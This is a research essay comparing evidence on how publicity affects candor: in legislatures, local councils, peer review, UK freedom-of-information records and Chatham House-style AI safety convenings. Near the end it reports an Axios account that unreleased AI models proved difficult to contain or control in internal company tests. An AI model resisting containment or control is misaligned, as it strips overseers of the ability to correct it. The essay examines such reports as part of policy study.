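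Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005), in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*, found that debates were better when held out of public view, mainly because members treated one another with more respect. Debates were also better in second chambers, in systems built around consensus, and on less polarized issues. Unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions usually followed high-quality debates.

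Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, report that politicians justify their positions more fully in public but show more respect in private. They attribute this to audience expectations, since voters in Western democracies expect politicians to give reasons but don't particularly expect them to respect their opponents. The philosopher Jon Elster had earlier argued that a speaker in public has to present even a selfish demand as good for everyone, and may moderate the demand to make that claim believable.

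Gardner and Woolley counted the reasons FOMC members gave and found that publicity did not reduce the number. That count measures something close to justification, so it would not have shown whether members became less respectful or less willing to give way.

The speech evidence, unlike the Swiss voting study, does not cleanly separate the effect of closed doors from other differences between meetings. Parliaments tend to close small committee meetings, where members know one another and the text can still be changed, and to hold large plenary debates in public after the parties have settled their positions. Members might be more respectful in committee even with a journalist in the room. The best debates came when several favorable conditions coincided, such as a less polarized issue in a closed session of a second chamber with weak party discipline, and Bächtiger and Beste concede that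 this combination is fairly rare.

The index also can't distinguish a sincere speech from a clever attempt to manipulate the listeners if both are polite and give good reasons. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, note that researchers have no agreed score at which a debate becomes good. So the index can show that closed debates are more respectful than open ones, but not that open ones are bad.

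Bächtiger and Beste also doubt that every debate needs every quality of good deliberation. In a televised debate, they would be satisfied with sound reasons from both sides, because the audience has to choose between the sides. They think respect and flexibility matter more where members must reach an agreement. They quote the political scientist Gerry Mackie's worry that arrangements that improve discussion, including closed meetings, also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

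### Town councils in Norway and Denmark

In both Norwegian and Danish municipalities, the full council elects standing committees and an executive board on which the main parties all sit, and members are supposed to look for common solutions. But since 1993 Norwegian law has required the committees and boards to meet in public, while Danish law requires theirs to meet in private. For *Do Open Meetings Affect Deliberation?*, Leirset (2021) interviewed 40 people, mostly local politicians, in two Norwegian and two Danish municipalities, and observed at least one meeting in each.

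Unlike the Chatham House Rule, the Danish rule bars members from passing on what anyone else said, even without naming the speaker. They may tell a journalist what they said themselves. The agenda is public, and the minutes show how each member voted. Local reporters use both to find out where the parties disagreed, then ring each side for its arguments. The Danish journalists whom Leirset interviewed did not much object to this. One said that when he was present, politicians talked more to him than to each other.

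In 1977, Danish officials defended closed meetings partly by predicting that open ones would push the real debate elsewhere. Leirset's interviews suggest that this happened in Norway. He asked politicians which meeting was best for constructive debate aimed at finding solutions, and his count includes 35 answers.

| Best meeting for constructive debate | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | 12 (closed) | 1 (open) |
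| Executive board | 5 (closed) | 0 (open) |
| Full council | 1 (open) | 3 (open) |
| Party's own preparatory meeting | 2 (closed) | 11 (closed) |

Norwegian parties usually hold at least two private meetings about an issue before it is decided, compared with about one in Denmark. Some also meet during breaks in the council session, or use a Facebook chat to agree on who will answer an opponent and how. Once a party has settled its view, its members rarely change their minds in the formal meeting, even if they hear a new argument. A Danish mayor, by contrast, said closed board meetings let him share early ideas and withdraw a proposal when someone made a good case against it.

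The shift matters because it leaves some politicians out of the discussion. Norwegian law also bars members of a committee or board from meeting informally to discuss its business, and when the local press complains about such meetings, the authorities usually uphold the complaint. But the law doesn't regulate parties' own meetings, so the easiest lawful way for a Norwegian politician to think aloud in private is with members of the same party. An opposition politician told Leirset that the governing group decided many issues in meetings the opposition couldn't attend, then stuck to those decisions even when better solutions existed. This resembles Swank and colleagues' model, in which a few committee members meet beforehand and outvote someone whose information they needed.

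The audience itself seems to matter, not only national habits. Danish politicians described their full council, the one formal body that meets in public in both countries, as boring political theater in which everything was already decided. Norwegian politicians said that committee discussions, which are always formally open, were freer when no journalist turned up.

Still, this is a study of opinions in four municipalities. Politicians have an interest in praising meetings where nobody checks on them, and Leirset had no interviews from before 1993 to show whether Norwegian parties already held as many private meetings. Danish politics may simply be more consensual. Leirset thinks his findings apply more widely because they agree with earlier research, but the findings are stronger evidence about where politicians feel able to talk than about whether Danish towns are better run.

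### Fifty American states

In *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, Harden and Kirkland (2020) examined whether openness makes legislatures less able to reach agreement and get things done, the question that matters most to opponents of open meetings. Each US state has its own open-meetings or "sunshine" law, passed at different times, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. Many legislatures later exempted themselves from rules that still bound city councils and school boards. Harden and Kirkland used the timing of both changes to compare states with and without open legislatures.

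In the supporting information to their article, the researchers list 23 works since 1999 that state, imply or assume that transparency makes negotiation harder. Most of these works consist of theory, surveys or laboratory experiments, which gave the researchers a reason to collect data on real legislatures.

Harden and Kirkland measured compromise in five ways: the share of bills that passed, the ideological distance between the parties, how loyally members voted with their party, whether the budget passed late, and whether spending changed steadily or stayed frozen and then jumped. They found almost no effect on any of these measures, which they had defined beforehand as an effect of less than half a standard deviation. For an average legislature, where members introduce 2,147 bills a year, their main estimates are consistent with a fall of at most about 107 bills passed.

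Spending is the exception, since budgets under open-meetings laws were significantly more likely to stay frozen and then jump in some versions of the analysis. Other researchers treat this pattern as a sign that a legislature has trouble making routine adjustments. The estimate is small, but its range of uncertainty extends beyond Harden and Kirkland's threshold. When they combined all five measures into one index of compromise, openness seemed to increase compromise slightly, but the measures were barely correlated, so the index is hard to interpret.

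Legislatures choose whether to open their meetings, so the ones that stayed open may have been those that found openness easiest. Harden and Kirkland tried to correct for this by giving more weight to states whose choice was hard to predict from their circumstances, and got similar results for most measures.

A later study of a different kind of publicity had similar results. For *Lights, Camera, Inaction?*, Lyons and Ryan (2025) spent two years phoning and emailing legislative staff to find out when each state chamber began to broadcast or stream its full floor sessions. They obtained dates for 91 of 98 chambers, from 1987 to 2022. Cameras had no clear effect on polarization, party loyalty, budgets or how many bills individual members moved forward. Chambers with cameras passed an estimated 19 or so fewer bills, from an average of 804, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Lyons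 and Ryan caution that their estimate for late budgets is too imprecise to be useful.

One result from the states favors secrecy. According to PoliSciData's *Is More Government Transparency Worse?*, Harden, Kirkland and Shea (2021) found in *Legislative Transparency and Credit Risk* that between 1995 and 2010 investors saw a state's bonds as less risky after its legislature exempted itself. Investors may have expected closed legislatures to manage money better. That would be a belief about deal-making, and the other measures don't confirm it. Investors' interests can also differ from those of residents who depend on state spending.

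### The dispute over Congress

The best-known claim that openness ruined compromise concerns the US Congress. Until the 1970s, congressional committees normally drafted bills in private, and the House of Representatives voted on most amendments without recording how each member voted. Reformers opened the committee sessions and had members' votes on amendments recorded by name. The Congressional Research Institute's *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy*, a brief that argues for more secrecy, blames these changes for much of what has gone wrong since.

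The brief's most specific argument is about amendments. Once votes were recorded by name, members could propose amendments on inflammatory subjects just to force opponents to vote on them, then use the votes in campaign advertisements. By the late 1970s these "November amendments", as members called them, had slowed the House so much that its leaders began to bar amendments from the floor, which deprived ordinary members of one of their main ways to influence a bill. The brief also argues that members in open committee sessions stuck to the party line to please outsiders, and that lobbyists had more time than voters to attend.

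The amendment story is plausible because the tactic depends on votes being recorded by name and because the leaders visibly reacted to it. Benesch and colleagues cite similar evidence from research on the nineteenth-century House, which switched from secret to open votes when electing its Speaker. Party leaders had favored the change, and party pressure on members increased at first.

Lyons and Ryan quote Representative Jeff Jackson, who said in 2023 that colleagues who "act like maniacs" in open committee meetings were calm and rational in closed ones. An American Political Science Association task force favored more private negotiation. In IVN's report on the task force, *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?*, the political theorist Simone Chambers accepts some closed meetings but says participants owe the public an explanation for closing them.

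The broader claim that sunshine reforms caused polarization is much weaker. Congress opened its meetings once, in a decade when much else changed in American politics, including the parties' support in the South. State legislatures adopted similar reforms at different times, and those that did became no more polarized than the others. This comparison is not decisive, because few people follow state legislatures and senators have far more reason than state representatives to perform for the cameras. But it means that opening a legislature does not generally polarize it.

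Members of Congress kept making compromises after the reforms. The Congressional Research Institute cites the 1986 tax reform and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, both negotiated behind closed doors, as proof that good laws need secrecy. These negotiations also show that open-meetings rules left members enough privacy to make deals when they wanted to. If bipartisan laws have become rarer since 1990, the rules of the 1970s can hardly be the whole explanation.

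There is better evidence that cameras changed how members of Congress talk. The House admitted them years before the Senate, so researchers could use the Senate as a comparison group. Lyons and Ryan cite one such study, by Gennaro and Ash, which found that language on the House floor became more emotional. Other research they cite found more filibusters after cameras came to the Senate, and more divisive speech in European parliaments.

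### Why some studies find effects and others don't

The studies that found effects measured how politicians behave, while the studies of American states mostly measured what legislatures produce. A party can vote more often against bills that will pass anyway, as in Switzerland, without changing how many become law. Lyons and Ryan likewise treat speeches for the cameras as separate from policy.

Both the Swiss and American studies measured party loyalty, so their results on it can be compared more closely. Publishing votes made Swiss members about 2 percentage points more loyal to their parties. Harden and Kirkland treated changes in party loyalty of less than 7 points as negligible, so they would have classed the Swiss effect that way. Their data also do not rule out an effect of that size. Three of their methods estimated that open-meetings laws raised loyalty by 4.2 points, raised it by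 1.5 points and lowered it by 1.8 points. Only the 4.2-point estimate was statistically significant. The two studies differ more on how large an effect must be to matter than on the facts.

Publicity should also have less effect where outsiders already know most of what happens. American lobbyists and party leaders were in the building before the doors or the video stream opened, and voting records were already available. Many chambers also had audio recordings or occasional television coverage. Swiss parties are comparatively weak, with little money and few ways to track 46 members who voted by raising their hands, so they learned much more from a searchable list of names than an American party leader would from a video feed. Consistent with this pattern, an earlier Swiss reform, the introduction of videos in 2006, did not change how closely the chamber's decisions followed voters' wishes.

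Finally, legislators can evade open-meetings rules, and many American states allow it. According to Harden and Kirkland's supporting information, 21 state legislatures have some exemption from their open-meetings law, and 19 of these exempt party caucuses, the private meetings of one party's members. In New Hampshire, Ohio and Wisconsin, only caucuses are exempt. Those legislatures kept their committees open but closed their caucuses, the kind of meeting that Norwegian politicians found most useful.

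This makes the American results hard to interpret as evidence about candor. Harden and Kirkland would find no effect if members kept talking as they always had, but also if members moved their bargaining from the committee room to the caucus and the legislature still passed as many bills. Counts of laws and late budgets can't distinguish these cases, even though moving to the caucus leaves the minority party out of the discussion.

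Evasion also limits how much openness helps voters. In a 2022 book described in the University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*, Harden and Kirkland conclude that open state legislatures have mainly helped organized interests, which have the resources to monitor them. If so, American legislators may have kept most of their ability to compromise partly because the public never paid much attention.

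## Signed peer review, disclosable records and the effect of naming the author

A transcript or a roll-call vote shows outsiders what someone said and who said it, so most studies of publicity can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the name. Peer review makes it possible to separate them. Before accepting a paper, a scientific journal's editors ask other experts for written comments, and they have traditionally hidden the reviewers' names from the authors. A journal can have reviewers sign comments that only the authors will read, or publish comments without names. *The present and future of peer review* points out that people use "open peer review" for both practices.

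### Signing for the authors

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomized trial that the BMJ, a British general medical journal, ran in early 1998. The journal sent each of 125 manuscripts to two reviewers and asked one of them, chosen at random, to let the manuscript's authors know his or her name. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer had been asked, scored each review from 1 to 5 on points such as its treatment of methods, its constructiveness and its support for its claims. The manuscript's authors also scored the reviews, without seeing names and before they knew whether the journal would accept their paper.

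Signing made almost no difference to the quality of reviews. Editors rated signed reviews 3.09 on average and unsigned ones 3.06, and the trial was large enough to rule out the 0.4-point difference they would have considered important. Both groups spent about the same time on their reviews. Signers recommended publication for 56 percent of papers and the others for 51 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

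The scores covered a review's content and tone but not its accuracy. An earlier experiment cited by van Rooyen and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. In it, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those who had to sign found no more of its errors than those who stayed anonymous.

The clearest effect was on whether reviewers agreed to review. Of those the journal asked to sign, 35 percent declined, compared with 23 percent of the others. The gap is only just statistically significant, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 24 points, and two earlier trials found no significant effect on refusals. Only nine of the 44 who declined in the signing group gave opposition to signed review as their main reason, although some of the rest may have found it easier to say they were busy.

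The quality scores don't reflect refusals, because the journal replaced each person who declined with another reviewer and scored only the reviews it received. Taken at face value, the figures mean that about one in six people who would otherwise have agreed to review declined because they had to sign. If those people had the harshest opinions or the most to lose, the remaining reviews could be just as good on average but cover a narrower range of views. Van Rooyen and colleagues had too few refusals to tell who was dropping out. A committee that needs one particular person's account of what happened can't replace that person the way a general medical journal can usually replace a reviewer.

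Reviewers had some reason to worry about how authors would take criticism. Authors gave an average score of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication, although the editors saw little difference between them.

A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* was more favorable to signing. *The academic impact of Open Science* reports that Walsh and colleagues found signed reviews there to be of significantly higher quality. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* adds that 76 percent of reviewers agreed to sign, and that signed reviews took longer, were more courteous and were more likely to recommend publication. If signing made reviewers more lenient about publication, some of the added courtesy may reflect reduced candor.

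### Signing for everyone

By the end of 1999 the BMJ was routinely telling authors who had reviewed their papers. It then tested the effect of letting the public read the signed reviews too. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports a trial that randomly divided 558 manuscripts into two groups; 471 stayed in the trial. Reviewers in one group learned, after agreeing to review, that the journal might post their signed report on its website beside the paper. The others knew that only the authors would receive it.

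Quality was again about the same, at 3.40 for the reviews that might appear online and 3.36 for the rest. Reviewers who expected a public audience spent 182 minutes on average instead of 157. This looks like the discipline effect, but editors did not find the reviews noticeably better. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra 25 minutes choosing safer words.

The BMJ posted reviews only for the papers it accepted, which were 22 percent of that group. A reviewer who recommended rejection could expect that the public would probably never see the report. The trial therefore put the least pressure on the reviewers whose candor was most likely to cause trouble.

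The trial's refusals are also weak evidence that reviewers dislike publicity. Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 55 percent declined, but they did so before they knew which group their paper was in, and the rate was almost identical in both groups. The usual reason was lack of time, and many never replied. The description of the trial may have put some people off, but this can't be checked because no comparison group received an ordinary invitation. Van Rooyen and colleagues accept that people who objected to public signing may have declined at this stage, in which case the quality result applies only to reviewers who didn't mind it.

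They also looked for damage to working relationships. For nearly five years, the journal enclosed a card with each paper so that reviewers and authors could confidentially report any harm from signed review. It received one report. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, and that feuds are more likely in small research communities.

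### Publishing the review without the name

The arrangement closest to a non-attribution rule is a published review whose writer can stay anonymous. Five Elsevier journals tried this, mostly from November 2014 to 2017, by publishing the reviewers' reports on every accepted paper. Reviewers who agreed to review could not opt out of publication, but they could choose whether to add their names. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot.

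After allowing for an existing decline in accepted invitations, Bravo and colleagues found that publishing the reports had no significant effect on willingness to review. The share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43.6 to 30.9 percent, but the decline seems to have begun before the pilot and also occurred at five similar Elsevier journals that did not take part. Publishing the reports did not significantly change how long reviewers took, and their recommendations and tone barely changed overall.

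Only 8.1 percent of the Elsevier reviewers agreed to put their names on the published reports. The journals asked them after they had finished writing, and those who said yes had recommended acceptance much more often than the rest. Someone who read only the signed reports would therefore overestimate how favorable the reviewers were. At the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 76 percent agreed to be named, but they were agreeing to let the authors know who they were rather than to a permanent public record.

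Reviewers who had neither a professorship nor a doctorate, whom Bravo and colleagues take to be mostly younger or working outside universities, did become more favorable during the pilot. Their estimated odds of giving a better recommendation nearly doubled. Their reports also became slightly more objective in style, and they accepted more invitations than before. Career-concerns theory predicts that publicity will affect newcomers most, as it did at the Fed. But these reviewers could keep their names out of print, so it isn't obvious why they became more generous. They may have doubted that anonymity would hold, or the pilot may have attracted more generous junior reviewers without changing how any individual reviewed.

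### Names among the reviewers

The reviewers of a paper often discuss it with one another before the editors decide. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at a 2022 academic conference on artificial intelligence to typed discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see one another's names. The papers' authors never learned the reviewers' names, and the person running each discussion always knew them.

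Reviewers posted slightly more when they were anonymous, at 0.53 posts per paper compared with 0.46, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference came from senior reviewers, who posted less when others could see who they were. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers posted equally often either way, although organizers usually expect anonymity to help junior people speak.

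Visible names did give senior reviewers more influence over decisions. Among papers with both junior and senior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score 50 percent of the time when names were visible and 40 percent when they were hidden. Rastogi and colleagues call this undue influence. It might also be reasonable deference, since senior reviewers may be right more often and the trial did not measure which decisions were correct.

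The reviewers did not report feeling less free when their names were visible. On a five-point scale, they rated their comfort in expressing an opinion at 4.10 with names and 3.85 without, a difference well within chance, although fewer than a quarter of them answered the survey. A language model scored their posts as equally polite in both conditions. So names can shift influence toward senior people without anyone noticing a loss of candor, which is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on asking participants whether they held back.

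| Trial or pilot | Who newly learned the reviewer's name or words | Quality or tone | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Authors learned the name | No difference | 35% declined, against 23% |
| BMJ, 2010 | The public might read the signed review | No difference, but 25 minutes longer | Not measured |
| Elsevier, 2019 | The public read the report, with the name optional | Little change overall | No clear change, but 8.1% agreed to be named |
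| AI conference, 2024 | Fellow reviewers learned the name | Equally polite | Not measured |

Anonymity can also fail after people have relied on it. In November 2025 a software fault in OpenReview, the platform that many AI conferences use, exposed the names of reviewers at several of them, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). *ECHO* (2026) reports that the fault affected more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, about 45 percent of the total. Many conferences already publish their reviews without names, so the fault mainly revealed who had written them. In Fehrler and Hahn's laboratory committees, the possibility of a leak made advisers share less, so a breach like this may make reviewers more guarded at later conferences, even if nothing leaks again.

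### What officials write down

Reviewers have to write something, so a researcher can examine what they wrote. People in meetings can also respond to publicity by leaving no record, and the British debate about freedom of information is largely about whether they do.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in 2005, lets anyone request recorded information from more than 100,000 public bodies. Government departments can withhold policy discussions, but usually only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. A civil servant who writes a frank memo therefore can't be sure who will read it. Former prime ministers have complained about this. Tony Blair argued that ministers weighing a hard decision would become very cautious, and David Cameron said the law was "furring up the arteries of government". According to Democratic Audit's *The Government's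 Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion*, Gus O'Donnell, formerly the country's most senior civil servant, said the law had "hamstrung" government, but when pressed he offered only isolated examples, one of them hypothetical.

The most thorough research came from the Constitution Unit at University College London. *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015), the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's record of a meeting with the unit's director, Robert Hazell, describes how the researchers divided the feared "chilling effect" into less thorough official advice, less frank discussion among ministers, and poorer records. They asked about it when interviewing 100 people for a study of central government and 20 more for a project on policy making. Ministers strongly believed the effect existed.

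The researchers concluded that the effect was negligible to marginal. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012), they found no harm to the quality of advice but thought that the written record might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice. Officials may have kept their candor but changed what they put on paper. Looking back in *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell say that records had become worse, but they blame email and mobile phones more than the law.

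It is hard to show that someone chose not to write something down. A missing memo looks the same whether its author feared disclosure, was short of time or settled the matter by telephone. The freedom of information law took effect across central government at once, so there are no unaffected departments to compare. Interviews are also unreliable, because officials who avoid keeping records have little reason to admit it and ministers who dislike the law have reason to say it does harm. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee gave weight to both the research and the testimony of senior figures, but could not say with any certainty whether the law had a chilling effect, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report*. The committee also noted that officials might be keeping fewer records because they feared a future public inquiry, which could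 publish the records regardless of the law.

Three years later the government appointed an independent commission, chaired by Lord Burns, to look again at whether officials had enough private space. It received about 30,000 responses, mostly through a campaign website, but none from the central government departments whose candor was in question. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016) found no evidence that the right of access needed to be restricted.

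The Commission's figures suggest that the risk of forced disclosure was small. Central government received over 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015 and used the main exemption for policy discussions about 8,000 times. Only 213 of those refusals reached the Information Commissioner, the regulator who hears appeals, and he ruled at least partly against the government in 90. The Commission argued that the risk would still affect how officials behaved, because they can't tell in advance which documents someone will request. It offered no measurements to support this prediction, but recommended changing the law to make clear that the need for private deliberation does not end when ministers reach a decision.

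There was equally little data in the dispute over risk registers, which list what could go wrong with a project. Kent County Council warned the Commission that if the registers became routinely public, staff might keep risks "in their heads", leading to nasty surprises later. The Open Government Network replied that publication makes it harder for organizations to quietly ignore a risk. Both arguments are plausible, and the Commission preferred to judge each document separately.

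Better evidence has since come from cases in which people were caught deleting records or avoiding keeping them. In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Ben Worthy (2025), one of the Constitution Unit researchers, reports that an inquiry into a failed energy subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no record of meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. The Covid inquiry obtained a message from Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, telling colleagues he was deleting their chat because "They can be captured in an FOI". In another chat, Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone mentioned freedom of information.

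These cases show that some senior people destroy or avoid records because of the law, but not how many do. They also give little support to the claim that disclosure stops people from speaking frankly, since the participants wrote messages frank enough that they wanted them gone. The record suffered instead, much as it did when Norwegian councillors moved their real debates to party meetings closed to journalists.

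Ordinary officials seem to have reacted differently. Those interviewed by Worthy and his colleagues thought they would get into more trouble for having no record than for having one, and if anything they had become more careful about keeping records. Worthy adds that departments' use of the exemptions for policy discussions has not jumped, but this is weak support, because officials who stopped writing sensitive memos would have fewer to withhold. The difference between the two groups is still believable, because superiors can punish a civil servant for a missing file, while ministers worry mainly about embarrassing headlines.

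The Constitution Unit conducted its interviews before software could cheaply transcribe any meeting. In 2010, an official did not have to do anything to keep a remark unrecorded. When an automatic note-taker is running, someone has to decide to switch it off, so speakers can no longer protect themselves just by leaving a remark out of the minutes. The FOMC is a better guide to how that might change a discussion, since its members knew staff were recording every word, although they also knew the public would read the transcripts.

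### No direct test of the Chatham House Rule

No published study seems to have compared candor in similar meetings with and without the Chatham House Rule or any other non-attribution rule. There are only opinions, such as the blog post *On the Chatham House Rule*, whose writer has attended several events under the Rule and found it more annoying than useful. The writer particularly dislikes the ban on revealing who was there, and would keep attendance secret only for people who ask.

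The Elsevier pilot is probably the nearest substitute, because outsiders could read the comments without learning who wrote them. It suggests that people accept publication of their words much more readily than publication of their names. But reviewers work alone and can revise a sentence before anyone sees it. People in a meeting speak in front of others, who know who made each remark and could repeat it with the name attached. Central banks that publish unattributed minutes face a similar situation, but researchers have no clean comparison there either.

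A direct test would not be difficult. The organizer of a large conference could randomly assign parallel sessions to be on the record or under the Rule, then ask participants privately afterwards what they believed but had not said. The invitation would have to state which rule applied, so that the organizer could also count the people whom publicity kept away. In the BMJ's 2010 trial, van Rooyen and colleagues could compare the reviews but could not count these people, because reviewers learned their group only after agreeing to take part.

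## Non-attribution rules at AI risk convenings

Organizers of AI risk convenings have adopted non-attribution rules without a direct test of whether the rules increase candor. Afterwards, some publish names but not arguments, others publish the arguments without names, and a few publish nothing.

### What four organizers published

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments, AI companies and researchers took part in closed sessions, and the government then published short accounts by the chairs, who did not name speakers. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023), for example, reports that "participants" welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, a British body that tests models. In a separate statement, the UK government did name companies, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, that accepted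 the importance of working with governments to test their next models. The chair's summary, also from the UK government, mentions that participants raised more ambitious policies, but does not identify who raised them.

The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days at a time. The fifth took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names several participants, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The participants spent three days drafting and signing a statement that urges governments to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

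Earlier dialogues also ended in statements, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists their signatories and where they worked. Its accounts of the meetings describe the topics but don't attribute arguments to anyone or mention disagreements. In Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, the scientists agreed on their text before meeting senior Chinese officials and company executives, so most of the powerful people took no part in the drafting. Several signatories did work for AI companies or state institutes, however.

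Singapore's government published the most names. The website of its April 2025 conference on AI safety research lists 111 participants with their job titles, including OpenAI's head of safety systems (SCAI, 2025). The conference led to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) credited more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and gave their employers. They included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from several government safety institutes. According to a disclaimer, everyone contributed in an individual capacity. This protects the employers, who don't have to answer for the text, more than the employees, whose names are on it.

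The Future Society, a nonprofit, published arguments from a closed session without naming the speakers. In December 2025 it gathered 36 experts from 12 countries in London to discuss serious AI incidents, as part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable. They came from governments, universities, civil society, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The session ran under the Chatham House Rule, but the organizers transcribed it, anonymized the contents and analyzed them with a software platform. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) sets out the ideas that gathered notable support and states that they are not a consensus.

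The transcript probably made the summary more accurate, but speakers also had to trust the organizers' data security as well as one another's discretion. FOMC members once wrongly believed that no transcripts of their meetings survived, and the reviewers whose names leaked from OpenReview had trusted it to keep them secret.

### Whom the speakers fear

Company staff who speak at these meetings usually owe their employers confidentiality, and their jobs and often much of their wealth depend on the company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped these terms after Vox reported them.

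A non-attribution rule doesn't change an employee's contract. If she reveals confidential test results, she breaks her agreement whether or not the notes name her. The law gives her only limited help. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that most whistleblower protections center on illegal conduct, so employees may keep quiet about practices that are alarming but lawful. It cites a recent California law, SB 53, as an attempt to close this gap. One recommendation from The Future Society's session was for legislators to clarify that non-disclosure agreements are void when companies use them to stop people from reporting AI hazards to the authorities.

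Researchers outside the companies need grants, and many need access to models or to information that only the companies have. Toner and colleagues note that anyone studying how far AI is automating AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A researcher who criticizes a company may worry that it will tell her less in future.

Funders also pay attention to meetings. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that the funder's grantee, a Washington think tank, held under the Chatham House Rule, with some parts off the record. Founders Pledge had made the grant partly because of the think tank's ability to attract important people, and it concluded that the workshop confirmed this ability. A grantee who knows that a funder is judging an event has a reason to make it look successful.

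Officials may fear seeming too close to a company they oversee or to a rival country. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn that outsiders might accuse participants of dealing improperly with adversaries, and that governments might see the meetings as unauthorized attempts to influence foreign policy. They expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which may limit what they can say. They consider hiding attendance from the public, but think organizers neither could nor should hide it from governments. Hiding the attendance list from the press therefore helps very little if a participant mainly fears her own government.

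A non-attribution rule doesn't protect speakers from the other people in the room, who are often the ones who can harm them most. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, for example, regularly brings together senior officials from seven governments and experts from industry, civil society and universities, according to Brookings, one of its two hosts. Remarks at these dialogues are anonymous under the Chatham House Rule, according to an editor's note in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but everyone present still knows who made them.

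The Chatham House Rule limits what participants may reveal, but it leaves them free to use what they hear. A funder can still deny the next grant to a researcher who dismissed the funder's favorite project, and a manager can leave an employee out of the next meeting for describing a failed safety test. The Vietnamese experiment suggests that listeners' power over a speaker matters more than the size of the audience. Profiled delegates were less likely to keep their seats, although voters seem to have paid little attention to the profiles.

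### What AI company employees told Axios

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported doubts that employees had mostly kept from the public. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

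Concern about the pace of AI was already public. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

Anonymity seems to have made employees more willing to criticize their own bosses. They said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An employee who says publicly that the whole industry is moving too fast may be repeating her company's position, but she looks disloyal if she says its leaders will put money first. This suggests that career concerns at AI companies are at least partly about loyalty, as they were in Vietnam, and not only about looking competent.

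The article doesn't show how common these doubts are. Worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. But Mills knew who the sources were, could compare their accounts, and gave the companies a chance to respond. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Unattributed meeting notes usually don't include replies like these.

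The employees could also choose their listener, and their managers were not on the call. A convening that includes those managers protects employees less than a conversation with a journalist does. Its advantage is that other experts can question a claim on the spot, but only if the employee is willing to make it there.

The article may make such candor harder, because attendees now have good reason to expect that journalists will want to know what AI company staff say in private. In Fehrler and Hahn's laboratory committees, the threat of a leak reduced information sharing among advisers as much as full openness did, so a rule that attendees don't trust may not protect discussion at all.

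### Guessing the speaker from the notes

Notes can also reveal a speaker without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose 30 people attend a workshop, and the organizer publishes unattributed notes that include a remark that a company's internal tests had missed a dangerous ability. Eight attendees work for AI developers, and three of those eight run safety tests. An outsider who knows who attended, and who assumes the speaker was describing her own work, can narrow the possible speakers from 30 to three.

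| What the outsider infers about the speaker | Attendees who fit | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| She attended the workshop | 30 | 1 in 30 |
| She works for an AI developer | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| She runs safety tests there | 3 | 1 in 3 |

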